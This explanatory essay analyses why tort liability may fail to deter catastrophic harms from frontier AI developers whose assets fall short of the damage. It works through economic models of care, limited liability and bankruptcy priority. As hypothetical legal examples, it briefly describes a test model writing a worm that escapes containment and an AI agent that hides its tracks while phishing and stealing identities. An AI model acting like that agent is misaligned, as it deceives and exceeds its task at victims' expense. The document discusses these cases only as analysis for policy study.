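# Judgment-proof AI developers and harms too large for liability to deter

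## How liability is meant to make companies careful, and why it may fail for AI

Tort liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to others outside any contract, such as when a factory's tank leaks into a neighbour's well. It compensates people who suffer a loss and gives anyone who might cause one a reason to prevent it. Both effects are limited by how much the injurer can pay. An injurer who cannot pay all the damages it owes is judgment-proof. Economists expect a judgment-proof company to take too little care, because it would not pay for all the harm it risks causing. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that for a company with large assets, the problem arises only with large catastrophes. Many AI experts think that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could cause catastrophes of that size.

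This matters for AI because some people expect lawsuits and insurers to make every developer adopt whatever safety methods researchers show to work. In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) expects courts to ask whether a company used well-established techniques for making its systems behave as intended. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist hope that insurance will reward safe developers as fire insurance once rewarded safer buildings. Dattani and Kvist founded an AI insurance company. If liability does little to deter the largest risks, the expectation that it will spread safety methods is weakest for the disasters people most want to prevent.

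### How a damages claim works

A person who has been harmed (the plaintiff) sues the person or company she blames (the defendant) in civil court. No prosecutor takes part and nobody goes to prison. If the plaintiff wins, the court orders the defendant to pay her money, called damages. In the United States this area of law, tort law, belongs mostly to the states. Judges have built most of it case by case, though legislatures can change it. It covers new technologies without a new statute. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that everyone, including AI developers, already owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk.

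The usual rule is negligence, under which the injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires (due care). A plaintiff must prove a duty, a breach of it, causation and damages. In one case that van der Merwe and colleagues imagine, researchers testing a new model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines around the world. The owner of a ruined machine would have to show that the company owed her reasonable care, that its containment fell short of that standard, that this caused her loss, and how much she lost. If the company had ignored safety practices that its competitors followed, the court would treat that as strong evidence of breach. Causation is often harder to prove. If a thief uses an AI model to steal someone's bank login, for example, the victim may never find out that a model was involved.

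Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm however careful it was. Courts apply this rule to a short list of unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas or keeping wild animals. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would add frontier AI development to the list. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this conceivable but note that courts are reluctant to lengthen the list. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the better rule for AI, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that risky work brings to outsiders. An example in Weil's case for liability shows how much the choice matters to a plaintiff. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent, hiding its tracks, sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. Under negligence, the victims would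 have to prove that the developer left out a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and they may be unable to do so. Strict liability would not require that proof.

Compensatory damages cover the victim's actual loss. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter, but they have traditionally required proof of malice or recklessness.

Plaintiffs and defendants settle the vast majority of claims before judgment. The law on AI is also very new. Seven families sued frontier developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes these suits as among the earliest tests of liability for harm from AI. Claims in other fields of law can already be large, though still within a company's means. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit,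 according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026).

### How the prospect of a claim changes a choice

Suppose that a company's activity has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident, and that a precaution costing $50,000 would remove the chance entirely. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, here $100,000. Buying the precaution therefore leaves the world better off by $50,000 on average. But if the people in danger are strangers to the company and no law makes it pay, the company bears only the cost of the precaution. It saves its $50,000 and the strangers carry the risk. (Customers would be better placed, since they can take their business elsewhere if they notice the danger. That is why the case for liability is strongest where the victims have no dealings with the company.)

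Under strict liability, the company's expected liability is the probability of having to pay multiplied by the sum it would actually pay, which here is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. The precaution costs $50,000, so a company that wants to keep its money buys it before any accident or lawsuit.

A negligence rule leads the company to buy the same precaution. A court asks, roughly, whether the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented, a comparison that the American judge Learned Hand wrote as a formula in a 1947 opinion. Here the precaution costs $50,000 and prevents $100,000 of expected harm, so a company that skipped it was negligent and owes the whole $10 million if the accident happens, while a company that bought it owes nothing. In *Liability for accidents*, a survey of the economic theory, Shavell (2008) sets out the general result that under either rule a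 company that can pay chooses the level of care that minimizes the total cost of accidents and precautions, provided that courts measure harm correctly and, for negligence, know the right level of care.

Strict liability and negligence lead to different results when the precaution is expensive. If it cost $150,000, neither rule would make the company buy it, and on these figures it wouldn't be worth buying. Under strict liability, the company would still face $100,000 of expected liability, so an activity that earns it only $60,000 would no longer be worth doing. Under negligence, it would owe nothing because it had done nothing wrong, and it would continue the activity at a net loss to society. Courts seldom close this gap by asking whether the activity was worth the risk. Weil observes that a court judging a road accident asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip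 was worth making. He expects courts to treat AI the same way and not ask whether a company should have built a given system at all.

This reasoning assumes that the injurer pays. If victims can trace the accident to the company only 40% of the time, its expected liability drops to $40,000, and the $50,000 precaution is no longer worth buying. Shavell gives the standard remedy, which is to divide the damages by the chance of having to pay them. An award of $25 million, of which $15 million is punitive, brings expected liability back to $100,000.

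Suppose instead that the victims are certain to win, but that the company's reachable assets, meaning what victims could collect from it and its insurers, come to $4 million. Expected liability is again $40,000, and the company again skips the precaution. This time a larger award does not help, because the victims will collect $4 million whether the court awards $25 million or $25 billion.

### Compensation and deterrence

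The same payment usually compensates victims and deters harm, but either can happen without the other. If the government paid every accident victim out of taxes, the victims would be compensated but the company would have no reason to be careful. If the company owed its $10 million to the treasury, it would have as much reason to be careful as if it owed the money to the victims, who would get nothing.

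Economists tend to think deterrence is a better reason for having liability than compensation. Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits consume a dollar or more in legal and other costs for each dollar that reaches a victim. Ordinary accident insurance pays victims far more cheaply. He concludes that if compensation were the only aim, it would be best to drop the liability system and rely on insurance.

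What counts as a good liability law depends on whether the aim is to compensate victims or to deter harm. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American nuclear operators can owe after an accident and requires them to insure up to that limit, which in effect leaves the public to bear any further losses. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects this model for AI, arguing that it makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims. He wants liability to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on how much a company expects to pay while it is still deciding what to build. The dispute over judgment-proof AI developers is also mainly about deterrence, which is the subject from here on.

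### The argument that liability cannot deter the largest risks

Stated as premises, the argument runs:

1. Liability deters an injurer only through what the injurer expects to lose.
2. That loss cannot exceed the injurer's assets and insurance.
3. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts, caps what investors lose as well.
4. The worst harms that AI could cause exceed every such cap.
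5. Some of those harms would leave nobody to sue or nobody to collect.

Therefore liability cannot deter the largest risks.

Versions of this argument are common in the literature, among both supporters and sceptics of liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who give liability a supporting role behind regulation, write that it cannot give a company a financial reason to take proper care against harms whose damages would exceed its capitalization. Weil, who wants liability to play the central role, agrees about compensatory damages. He calls the difficult cases uninsurable risks, meaning risks of harm so large that no court could in practice enforce a damages award for it and no insurer could cover one. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such catastrophes. But he thinks courts could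 address these risks indirectly by awarding extra damages after a near miss, an incident with harm small enough to compensate that shows a much larger disaster was possible.

One premise of this argument, that an injurer cannot pay more than it and its insurers have, is close to a truism, and it already applies to small companies that cause modest harms. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) argues that young firms selling AI legal services have so little money that they probably do not take full account of the losses they may cause their users. The other premise, that the worst AI harms would exceed what any company and its insurers could pay, is an empirical claim and less certain, because companies' resources vary a great deal. Trout thinks it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay an extra $20 billion, which is about the most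 he believes commercial insurers could cover for one company. The argument therefore applies to these companies only when the harm is very large.

The first premise has a different kind of weakness, because it assumes that a company estimates its own losses accurately. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies most eager to release a model will be those that most underestimate its dangers. Liability would deter such a company too little even if it had unlimited assets.

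Liability for AI has other serious problems, separate from the judgment-proof argument, that would remain even if developers could pay for any harm they caused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice and partly because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. Ramakrishnan fears that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models.

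The conclusion that liability "cannot deter" a disaster could mean that it gives a company no reason to avoid one, or that the reason it gives is too small. If a company with $20 billion in reachable assets runs a one in a thousand risk of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. The company's expected liability is only $20 million, if courts still work and the victims win. It therefore has some incentive to prevent the disaster, but only a fiftieth of what it ought to have. It would pay $5 million for a measure that removed the risk but would refuse to pay $200 million, even though the measure would prevent $1 billion of expected harm.

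Weil remarks in Noema that a company already facing bankruptcy has no further reason to care about additional harm. This applies only to the severity of a disaster that is certain to ruin the company. The company would save nothing by making such a disaster half as bad, but it would still cut its expected liability in half by making the disaster half as likely.

The first four premises therefore support only the weaker reading, that liability deters the largest risks too little. The size of the shortfall depends on how far the harm exceeds the money available to pay for it. The stronger reading requires expected liability to fall to zero. Only the fifth premise could show that, because it concerns harms such as human extinction, which would leave no plaintiff and no court.

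## The judgment-proof problem: how limited assets weaken the incentive to take care

How far liability falls short as a deterrent depends on how much care a company takes when it could not pay in full for the harm it risks. Economists first modelled this choice in the 1980s. Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, compared how injurers who cannot pay for all the harm they cause behave under strict liability and negligence. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, credits Summers with that comparison and extends the analysis to insurance and to whether injurers engage in a dangerous activity at all. Most later work changes one assumption of this model and checks which results still hold.

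### The model

The model has four quantities:

- x is what the injurer spends on care.
- p(x) is the chance of an accident. It falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the dollar before.
- h is the size of the harm if the accident happens.
- y is the injurer's reachable assets.

The total cost of accidents to society is the money spent on care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)h

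The best level of care makes this sum as small as possible. Another dollar of care is worth spending as long as it prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, so the best level is the point where the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar's worth:

−p′(x)h = 1

Here p′(x) is the change in the chance of an accident for each extra dollar of care. It is negative because care makes accidents less likely, so −p′(x) is positive.

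Under strict liability the company adds up its own costs instead:

x + p(x)min(h, y)

The term min(h, y) means the smaller of h and y, because victims can collect no more than the company has. If y is at least as large as h, this is the same sum as society's, and the company chooses the best level of care. If y is smaller than h, the company minimises x + p(x)y, and it stops spending where

−p′(x)y = 1

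The harm no longer appears in the condition, so once h exceeds y, a disaster ten or a thousand times worse doesn't change how much care the company takes. A dollar of care saves the company less when it has less to lose, so care falls as y falls. Shavell shows that below some level of assets, the injurer takes no care.

### A $100 billion company and a $10 trillion harm

Suppose an activity could do $10 trillion of harm and the company running it has reachable assets of $100 billion. In billions of dollars, h is 10,000 and y is 100. If the company spends x billion dollars on care, the chance of the disaster is p(x) = 0.02e^(−x). The chance is 2% if the company spends nothing, and each $1 billion of care removes about 63% of the remaining chance. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic short.

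The total cost to society is x + 200e^(−x), which is smallest when e^x = 200, or x of about 5.3. Spending $5.3 billion leaves a 0.01% chance of the disaster and an expected harm of $1 billion. The company's total cost is x + 2e^(−x), which is smallest when e^x = 2, or x of about 0.69. It therefore spends $690 million, which leaves a 1% chance of the disaster and an expected harm of $100 billion. The company saves $4.6 billion on care, while expected harm rises by $99 billion, almost all of it borne by others.

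If the possible harm were $20 trillion, the best amount to spend on care would rise to about $6 billion, but the company would still spend $690 million.

The company spends nothing on care if its assets are $50 billion or less. Its first dollar of care would reduce its expected liability by 0.02y dollars, where y is its assets in billions of dollars, and that is at most one dollar when y is 50 or less. The table shows the results for other companies facing the same danger. Its last two columns assume that a court sets due care at the best level, $5.3 billion.

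| Reachable assets ($bn) | Care under strict liability ($bn) | Chance of disaster | Expected harm ($bn) | Care under negligence ($bn) | Expected harm ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 2% | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 1% | 100 | 0.69 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.1% | 10 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 4.4 | 0.025% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 0.01% | 1 | 5.3 | 1 |

Above the $50 billion floor, a company with ten times the assets runs a tenth of the risk under strict liability. That ratio comes from the exponential curve, and a different curve would give different numbers. If a cheap measure removed most of the danger, a company with modest assets would buy it.

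In this model, the $100 billion company has no reason to buy insurance for the rest of the harm. An insurer that offered full cover at a fair price, and could check that the company spent $5.3 billion on care, would charge a premium of $1 billion, so the company would pay $6.3 billion in all. Without insurance, its care and expected liability total $1.69 billion. Most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on strangers. Shavell finds that an injurer who is indifferent to risk never buys cover voluntarily in this position, and that one who dislikes risk buys it only if its assets exceed a critical level. This is one reason some people want to make insurance compulsory.

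### Why negligence works at lower asset levels

Write d for the due care that a negligence rule requires, and suppose that the court sets it at the best level. The company can spend d and be free of the whole bill, or spend less and risk losing everything it has. It complies if

d ≤ x + p(x)y

where x is the care it would choose if it decided to be negligent. In the example, the right-hand side works out at ln(0.02y) + 1, and the company complies once y reaches 10,000 divided by e (about 2.718), which is about $3,680 billion. Under strict liability it would need the full $10,000 billion to choose the same care.

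The two rules lead a company with $4 trillion to take different levels of care. Under strict liability, each extra dollar of care only slightly reduces the chance that the company will have to pay damages, so it stops at $4.4 billion of care and expects to pay another $1 billion in damages. Under negligence, spending $5.3 billion on care removes the threat of damages altogether, so the company spends that much rather than face a total expected cost of $5.4 billion. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) also finds that negligence produces the best level of care over a wider range of assets than strict liability does, even when the injurer pays for care out of the assets that victims could collect.

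The $100 billion company, though, takes the same care under a negligence rule as under strict liability. Due care would cost it $5.3 billion and being negligent costs it $1.69 billion, so it chooses to be negligent. On this curve, a negligence rule makes a company take the best care when the harm is up to about 2.7 times its assets. For this company, that limit is about $270 billion, far below $10 trillion.

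A court could get more care from an injurer with limited assets by lowering the standard of due care. In *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2003), the court lowers it to the most care that the injurer would rather provide than be negligent and risk liability. For the $100 billion company, this standard is $1.69 billion. The company complies, raising its care from $690 million and cutting the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.37%. Expected harm falls from $100 billion to about $37 billion. But a richer company held to the same standard would also stop at $1.69 billion, so Ganuza and Gomez make due care depend on the injurer's wealth or, where one standard has to apply to everybody, on how wealth is distributed among injurers.

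All of this requires a court that can determine what due care is. The model assumes the court knows the curve p(x). A judge in a case about a frontier AI system would have to work out which precautions were worth their cost against a disaster that may never have happened before, and might fall back on what other developers do. Suppose the industry usually spends $2 billion and the court accepts that as due care. Every company with more than about $136 billion in assets then spends exactly $2 billion. The chance of disaster stays at 0.27% and the expected harm at $27 billion. Under strict liability, a company able to pay the whole $10 trillion would have reduced the expected harm to $1 billion, and no court would have needed to know which precautions to require.

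The rules on causation create a further difficulty. A negligent defendant can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had taken due care. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan add this defence to the model in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* and find that, in the basic case, the advantage of the negligence rule disappears. In the example, the best care still leaves a 0.01% chance of disaster, so a negligent company expects to pay only for the risk above that level. For the company with $4 trillion, this cuts expected liability by $400 million and the total cost of being negligent from $5.4 billion to $5.0 billion. That is less than the $5.3 billion cost of due care, so the company goes back to being negligent and spends $4.4 billion on care. The asset level at which it would comply rises back to $10 trillion.

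How much this matters in practice depends on whether a defendant can prove that due care would not have prevented the harm. A driver can sometimes show that braking in time was impossible. A developer whose model had caused a catastrophe might struggle to show that a better-tested model would have caused it too. If the developer couldn't show this, negligence would keep its advantage.

### Too much of the dangerous activity

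Limited assets also distort the decision whether to engage in the activity at all. Write b for the benefit that the company gets from it. Society gains from the activity, carried out with the best care, only if

b > x + p(x)h

The judgment-proof company goes ahead whenever b exceeds x + p(x)y, a much lower threshold than if it had to pay for all the harm it caused. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because its assets limit what it expects to pay.

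In the example, the activity is worth doing with the best care if it brings in more than $6.3 billion, but the $100 billion company does it for anything above $1.69 billion. If the company expects to earn $3 billion, it goes ahead and gains $1.3 billion on average. Society loses nearly $98 billion on average, because the company spends only $690 million on care and leaves $100 billion of expected harm.

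Strict liability normally discourages activities that are not worth their risk but that negligence liability does not deter. It fails to discourage a judgment-proof company, which cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. According to Shavell, safety regulation does not fix this, because a company that follows every required precaution still does not bear the expected harm of its activity. A frontier AI developer, for example, could take every precaution worth its cost and still train or release a more capable model when doing so was not worth the risk.

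### When care comes out of the same money

Shavell assumed that care costs effort and leaves the injurer's assets untouched, as when a driver pays attention. He did this mainly for convenience. A company's care mostly costs money, and money spent on care is no longer there for victims to collect. With this change, the company minimises

x + p(x)(y − x)

as long as it could not pay in full. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, shows that under strict liability such an injurer may take too little care or too much, and that victims do not always fare better when the injurer is richer.

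Two forces pull against each other here. If the company spends a dollar on care and the accident happens anyway, it has one dollar less to hand over, so the dollar of care really cost it only 1 − p(x). This works as a subsidy and encourages care. But the company also has less left to lose, so avoiding the accident is worth less to it. Miceli and Segerson write the balance as

−p′(x)(y − x) = 1 − p(x)

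which can give more or less care than Shavell's condition.

For a rare catastrophe the difference is tiny, because the subsidy is only as large as the chance of the accident. In the example, the $100 billion company spends about $3 million more than before, on a budget of $690 million. A company with $1 trillion spends about $2 million less. Overspending, the surprising result in Beard's paper, happens only if the company's assets are within a range about $1 billion wide near $10,005 billion, and the company then overspends by at most $100,000. The effect would be large for a small company that often has accidents. If the chance of an accident were 30%, each dollar of care would cost that company 70 cents.

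MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, uses the same change to challenge the ranking of negligence and strict liability. When care takes effort, injurers who dislike risk take more care under negligence. When it costs money, MacMinn finds that both individuals and corporations take more care under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan trace his result to the causation defence. Under that defence, a negligent company pays only for accidents that due care would have prevented. It therefore pays less often, gets a smaller subsidy and takes slightly less care. In the example, the gap between the two rules is about $100,000. MacMinn's result is a reason to doubt any general claim that negligence suits judgment-proof injurers better, but it matters little for unlikely disasters of this size.

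Lawsuits also cost money, which matters more for very small companies. In Miceli and Segerson's model, both sides have legal costs, and the injurer pays its lawyers before victims collect anything. If the injurer's assets are no greater than the two sides' combined legal costs, nobody sues and it takes no care. A somewhat richer company may deliberately spend enough on care that its remaining assets aren't worth suing for. Victims would therefore have no financial reason to sue a start-up with $2 million if the case would cost each side $1 million, even if the start-up could pay for part of the harm.

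### Measures that make an accident smaller

In the model so far, care makes an accident less likely but doesn't affect how bad it is, which is roughly true of a pilot's care before a crash. Lifeboats, by contrast, save many of the people in a shipwreck but do nothing to prevent one. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) studies cases where care reduces the size of the harm, or both its size and its probability, and its results differ sharply from Shavell's.

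Suppose the chance of disaster is fixed at 1%, and a developer could spend $2 billion on a system that shuts down every running copy of its model within minutes. The system would reduce the harm in a disaster from $10 trillion to $1 trillion. That lowers expected harm by $90 billion, so society should want the system built. But the $100 billion company wouldn't build it, because it would lose its $100 billion in a disaster with or without the system.

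Here the company takes either the best care or none, rather than gradually less as its assets shrink, because it is in effect choosing whether to be able to pay for the harm. If it chooses to be able to pay, it bears all the harm and has every reason to reduce it. Otherwise, it gains nothing by spending money to make the disaster smaller. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that the injurer takes the best care only if its assets are at least the reduced harm plus the cost of care divided by the chance of an accident. In this example that is $1 trillion plus $200 billion, or $1.2 trillion. A company with $1.1 trillion could therefore pay for the smaller disaster in full but still would not build the system, because building it would cost $2 billion plus $10 billion of expected liability, while doing without it costs $11 billion.

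A negligence rule helps more here than it did with preventive care. If the court treats the shutdown system as due care, a company that builds it owes nothing, so any company with at least $200 billion will build it. The causation defence does not change this. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that a negligent injurer that pays only for the extra harm it caused has the same reason to comply, because that extra harm already exceeds its assets.

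Most companies can both make a disaster less likely and reduce its harm, and limited assets change how they divide their spending between the two. Suppose the developer can spend on prevention along the original curve and also buy the $2 billion shutdown system. The best plan is to buy the system and spend $3.0 billion on prevention, which leaves an expected harm of $1 billion. A company with $2 trillion skips the system and spends $3.7 billion on prevention. Compared with the best plan, the disaster is half as likely but ten times as bad, so the expected harm is $5 billion. This is a second way a judgment-proof company can overspend on prevention, and *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2006) distinguishes it from Beard's subsidy. The $100 billion company underspends on both prevention and the shutdown system.

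Some measures, such as a motorist slowing down, reduce both the chance and the size of harm. Limiting how widely a developer distributes a new model might be another. With such measures, the injurer takes the best level of care or, if its assets are too small, less than that but generally more than none. The example of the shutdown system does not prove that companies will never limit damage, because that system does nothing to prevent the disaster and has no other use to the company.

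Harm may also vary from one accident to the next for reasons outside the company's control. Suppose that 99% of accidents do $10 billion of harm and 1% do $10 trillion, for an average of about $110 billion. The $100 billion company pays in full for the common accidents but can pay only $100 billion for the rare ones, so it expects to pay about $11 billion per accident, a tenth of the average harm. On the original curve it would spend nothing on care, although the best level is $790 million.

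Dari Mattiacci and de Geest examine one remedy for this, charging the injurer the average harm of that type of accident regardless of the harm it actually did. The company would then lose its whole $100 billion in every accident, and would spend $690 million. Punitive damages for the smaller accidents could achieve the same result, but a court would need to know the company's assets and the whole range of possible harms, whereas the first method requires only the average. Both remedies solve the problem completely only if the company's assets are at least as large as the average harm. Weil's proposal for extra damages after a near miss relies on the same idea of collecting for the large disaster while the company can still pay.

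The remedy also depends on the same kind of care preventing both small and large accidents. If a developer could avoid the common $10 billion accidents without reducing the risk of the $10 trillion one, charging more for the common ones would only lead it to avoid those. The remedy works badly for measures that reduce the size of harm, because a company that owes the average sum regardless of an accident's size gets no credit for making one smaller. Punitive damages also make it more expensive for a company to be able to pay, which pushes some companies to choose to be unable to pay.

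### Companies that cannot pay and companies that victims cannot hold liable

Summers and Shavell used their terms for two different problems. A company may be unable to pay a judgment, or victims may never obtain one because they cannot find the company, cannot prove that it caused the harm, run out of time to sue, or have claims too small to be worth a lawyer's fee. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan use "judgment proof" only for the company that cannot pay and "disappearing defendant" for the company that escapes judgment. There is a limit to what a judgment-proof company pays, while a disappearing defendant pays, on average, a fraction of the harm.

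In the basic model, a company with ample money that sometimes escapes liability can take as little care as a judgment-proof company. If victims win their case with probability a, the company with ample money minimises x + ap(x)h. When a equals y/h, this becomes x + p(x)y, which is what the judgment-proof company minimises. For example, a company that can pay $10 trillion but is held liable only once in a hundred times spends $690 million on care, the same as a company with $100 billion that is always held liable.

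The difference matters for measures that reduce the size of the harm. Suppose again that a disaster has a fixed 1% chance and that the $2 billion shutdown system would reduce the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion. A company with $1 trillion, certain to be liable, would pay $1 trillion after a disaster with or without the system, so it does not build it. A company that could pay in full but has only a 10% chance of being liable expects to pay $10 billion without the system and $1 billion with it, so it builds it. The second company's expected liability rises with every dollar of harm, which gives it some reason to prevent each one.

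The two problems tend to affect different AI harms. A developer whose model helped a thief steal a bank login could easily pay for the loss, but the victim might never sue. If a catastrophe were traced to one laboratory, the victims might know whom to sue but be unable to collect more than a small part of their losses. Some disasters would involve both problems. An engineered pandemic, for example, might cause more harm than the developer could pay for and leave little evidence that a model had helped its maker.

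When both problems are present, they usually make each other worse. The company then minimises x + ap(x)y, so its care depends on the product ay. In the example, the $100 billion company spends $690 million on care if it is certain to be liable. If it has an even chance of escaping judgment, it has only $50 billion at stake on average, the level at which it spends nothing. The exception is a company that would otherwise overspend because its care comes out of the same assets. For that company, a modest chance of escaping liability can bring care back toward the best level.

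## Limited liability: what shareholders, lenders and managers can lose

The amount victims can collect from a corporation differs from the amount it stands to lose, although the models so far used the company's reachable assets for both. Victims can collect only money and property that a court can hand over. Shareholders do not owe the company's debts, but they can lose the whole market value of their shares, much of which reflects the future profits investors expect the company to earn.

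### What victims can collect and what owners can lose

Suppose a developer has a market value of $1 trillion, holds $80 billion in cash, and owns little else that anyone could sell. Its model causes $10 trillion of harm, and a court holds it liable for all of it. The victims collect about $80 billion. The shareholders lose $1 trillion, because creditors are paid before owners in bankruptcy and the creditors' claims are ten times what the company was worth.

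Whether victims get any of the other $920 billion depends on whether the business survives. A bankruptcy court can keep a company running and give its value to the people it owes. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) describes Johns-Manville, an asbestos company whose reorganisation put $1.7 billion, the bulk of its value, into a trust for victims. The trust ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and the rest were worth an estimated $6 billion. An AI developer's future profits would be harder to pass on, because they depend on staff who can leave and on customers and governments still wanting its models after a disaster.

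The owners lose $1 trillion either way, so the deterrent can be much larger than the compensation. How much of that loss comes from liability depends on whether the disaster would ruin the business anyway. If it would, owners would lose $920 billion under any legal system, and liability adds only the other $80 billion. If the business would otherwise survive, liability costs them the whole $1 trillion.

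On the cost curve from the previous section, a company that can lose only its $80 billion in cash spends $470 million on care and leaves a 1.25% chance of disaster. If it can lose its full market value of $1 trillion, it spends $3.0 billion and the chance falls to 0.1%. That spending is still well below the best level of $5.3 billion.

Settlements can weaken the deterrent again. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a company with $3 billion in net assets that does $10 billion of damage. Its victims can never collect more than $3 billion, and a trial is slow and might fail, so they may accept $2.5 billion and leave the company in business. The $1 trillion developer could settle for a much smaller share of its value. If bankruptcy would destroy its business and leave victims with $80 billion, they would do better to accept a settlement of $100 billion. Owners who expected to settle for $100 billion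 would spend $690 million on care, the same as the owners of a company worth a tenth as much.

### The lopsided bet

Limited liability also changes how owners judge a gamble. Say the developer can release a new model early. There is a 99% chance that this adds $50 billion to the company's value, and a 1% chance that it causes the $10 trillion disaster. Ignoring any benefit to customers, the bet looks like this:

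| | Owners ($bn) | Everyone, owners included ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Release goes well (99%) | +50 | +50 |
| Disaster (1%) | −1,000 | −10,000 or worse |
| Average | +39.5 | −50.5 or worse |

On average, the release is a gain for the owners but a loss for society. The owners would accept a chance of disaster of up to about 4.8%, but the release is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below about 0.5%.

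Owners with less to lose have more reason to take the bet. If a struggling rival worth $20 billion could gain the same $50 billion from an early release, its owners would come out ahead on average as long as the chance of disaster was below about 71%. Companies that have fallen behind may therefore have the strongest reason to gamble.

### Where victims stand in bankruptcy

In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders, to whom the company has pledged particular property, are paid first. Tort victims and other unsecured creditors, such as suppliers and most bondholders, then share what is left in proportion to what each is owed, and shareholders are paid last.

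Suppose the developer owes $50 billion on a loan secured on everything it owns, and another $30 billion to suppliers and bondholders. The secured lenders take $50 billion of its $80 billion in assets. That leaves $30 billion for the remaining claims, which total $10.03 trillion, so the victims get $29.9 billion, or about 0.3 cents for each dollar of harm. Paying the victims before the suppliers and bondholders would add only $90 million, because the victims already get nearly everything the secured lenders leave. Paying them before the secured lenders too would bring their share back to $80 billion.

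The order in which creditors are paid matters more in a small bankruptcy. If a start-up has $10 million left after paying its secured lenders, and owes suppliers $10 million and victims $10 million, the victims recover half their loss. They would recover all of it if they were paid before the suppliers.

### Putting assets out of reach

A company can plan for this order of payment before any accident happens. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) begins with New York taxis in the 1990s, when people injured by cabs often won in court and then found nothing to collect. A taxi owner's most valuable asset was a medallion, a licence worth about $275,000, and many owners had borrowed so much against theirs that little was left for victims. Large fleets had also split themselves into companies with two or three medallions each.

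In the model, an owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value and will bring in another $200. There is a 10% chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. If the loan is secured, the lender gets its $300 back even if there is an accident, so in this example it charges no interest, and accident victims get the remaining $200. If victims were paid first, they would get the whole $500 and the lender nothing, so the lender would ask for a repayment of $333 to make up for the risk. On average, securing the loan moves $30 from victims to the owner.

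Putting victims ahead of lenders can make the owner less careful, because it makes his loan more expensive. Suppose he can spend $18 to cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. With the secured loan he has $200 to lose, so the precaution is worth $20 to him and he takes it. With the $333 loan he has only $167 to lose, so the precaution is worth $16.70 and he skips it.

But an owner who is free to borrow more won't stop at $300. He can borrow another $200 against the future takings and spend it, after which an accident costs him nothing. Che and Spier propose a Limited Seniority Rule, under which debt up to the amount the business needs ranks ahead of victims and any further borrowing ranks behind them. The owner then borrows $300 and takes the precaution. They also find that, at a fixed level of borrowing, making the lender pay for harm the owner can't cover is worse than either ranking,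 because the lender would ask for $389 in repayment and leave the owner only $111 to lose. That result depends on the lender being unable to check how careful the borrower is. If it could check accurately, full lender liability would produce the best level of care.

Borrowing does not protect a company from victims' claims if it keeps the cash, because they can collect that instead. Steven Schwarcz raised this objection to Lynn LoPucki, a law professor who had argued in 1996 that such arrangements were destroying the liability system. The company therefore has to pay the money out, and Che and Spier's 2005 draft lists ways to do so, such as dividends, share buybacks and higher salaries. A company can also sell its future income to a separate legal entity, as David Bowie did with the royalties from his old albums, or sell its factory and lease it back. A developer that rents its data centres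 is in much the same position without meaning to shield anything.

When most of a company's value is future profit, paying out cash reduces what victims can collect much more than it weakens deterrence. If the $1 trillion developer pays its shareholders a $50 billion dividend, the amount victims could collect falls from $80 billion to $30 billion. The shares are still worth about $950 billion, so on the same cost curve the company cuts its spending on care by only about $50 million. Courts can reverse payments that a company makes to avoid debts it expects, but they seldom reverse an ordinary dividend paid years before an accident.

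Subsidiaries weaken deterrence more. Suppose a parent company worth $3 trillion develops its models in a subsidiary worth $100 billion. If courts treat the two as separate, the parent can lose only the $100 billion, and it spends $690 million on care. If all of the parent's assets were at risk, it would spend $4.1 billion.

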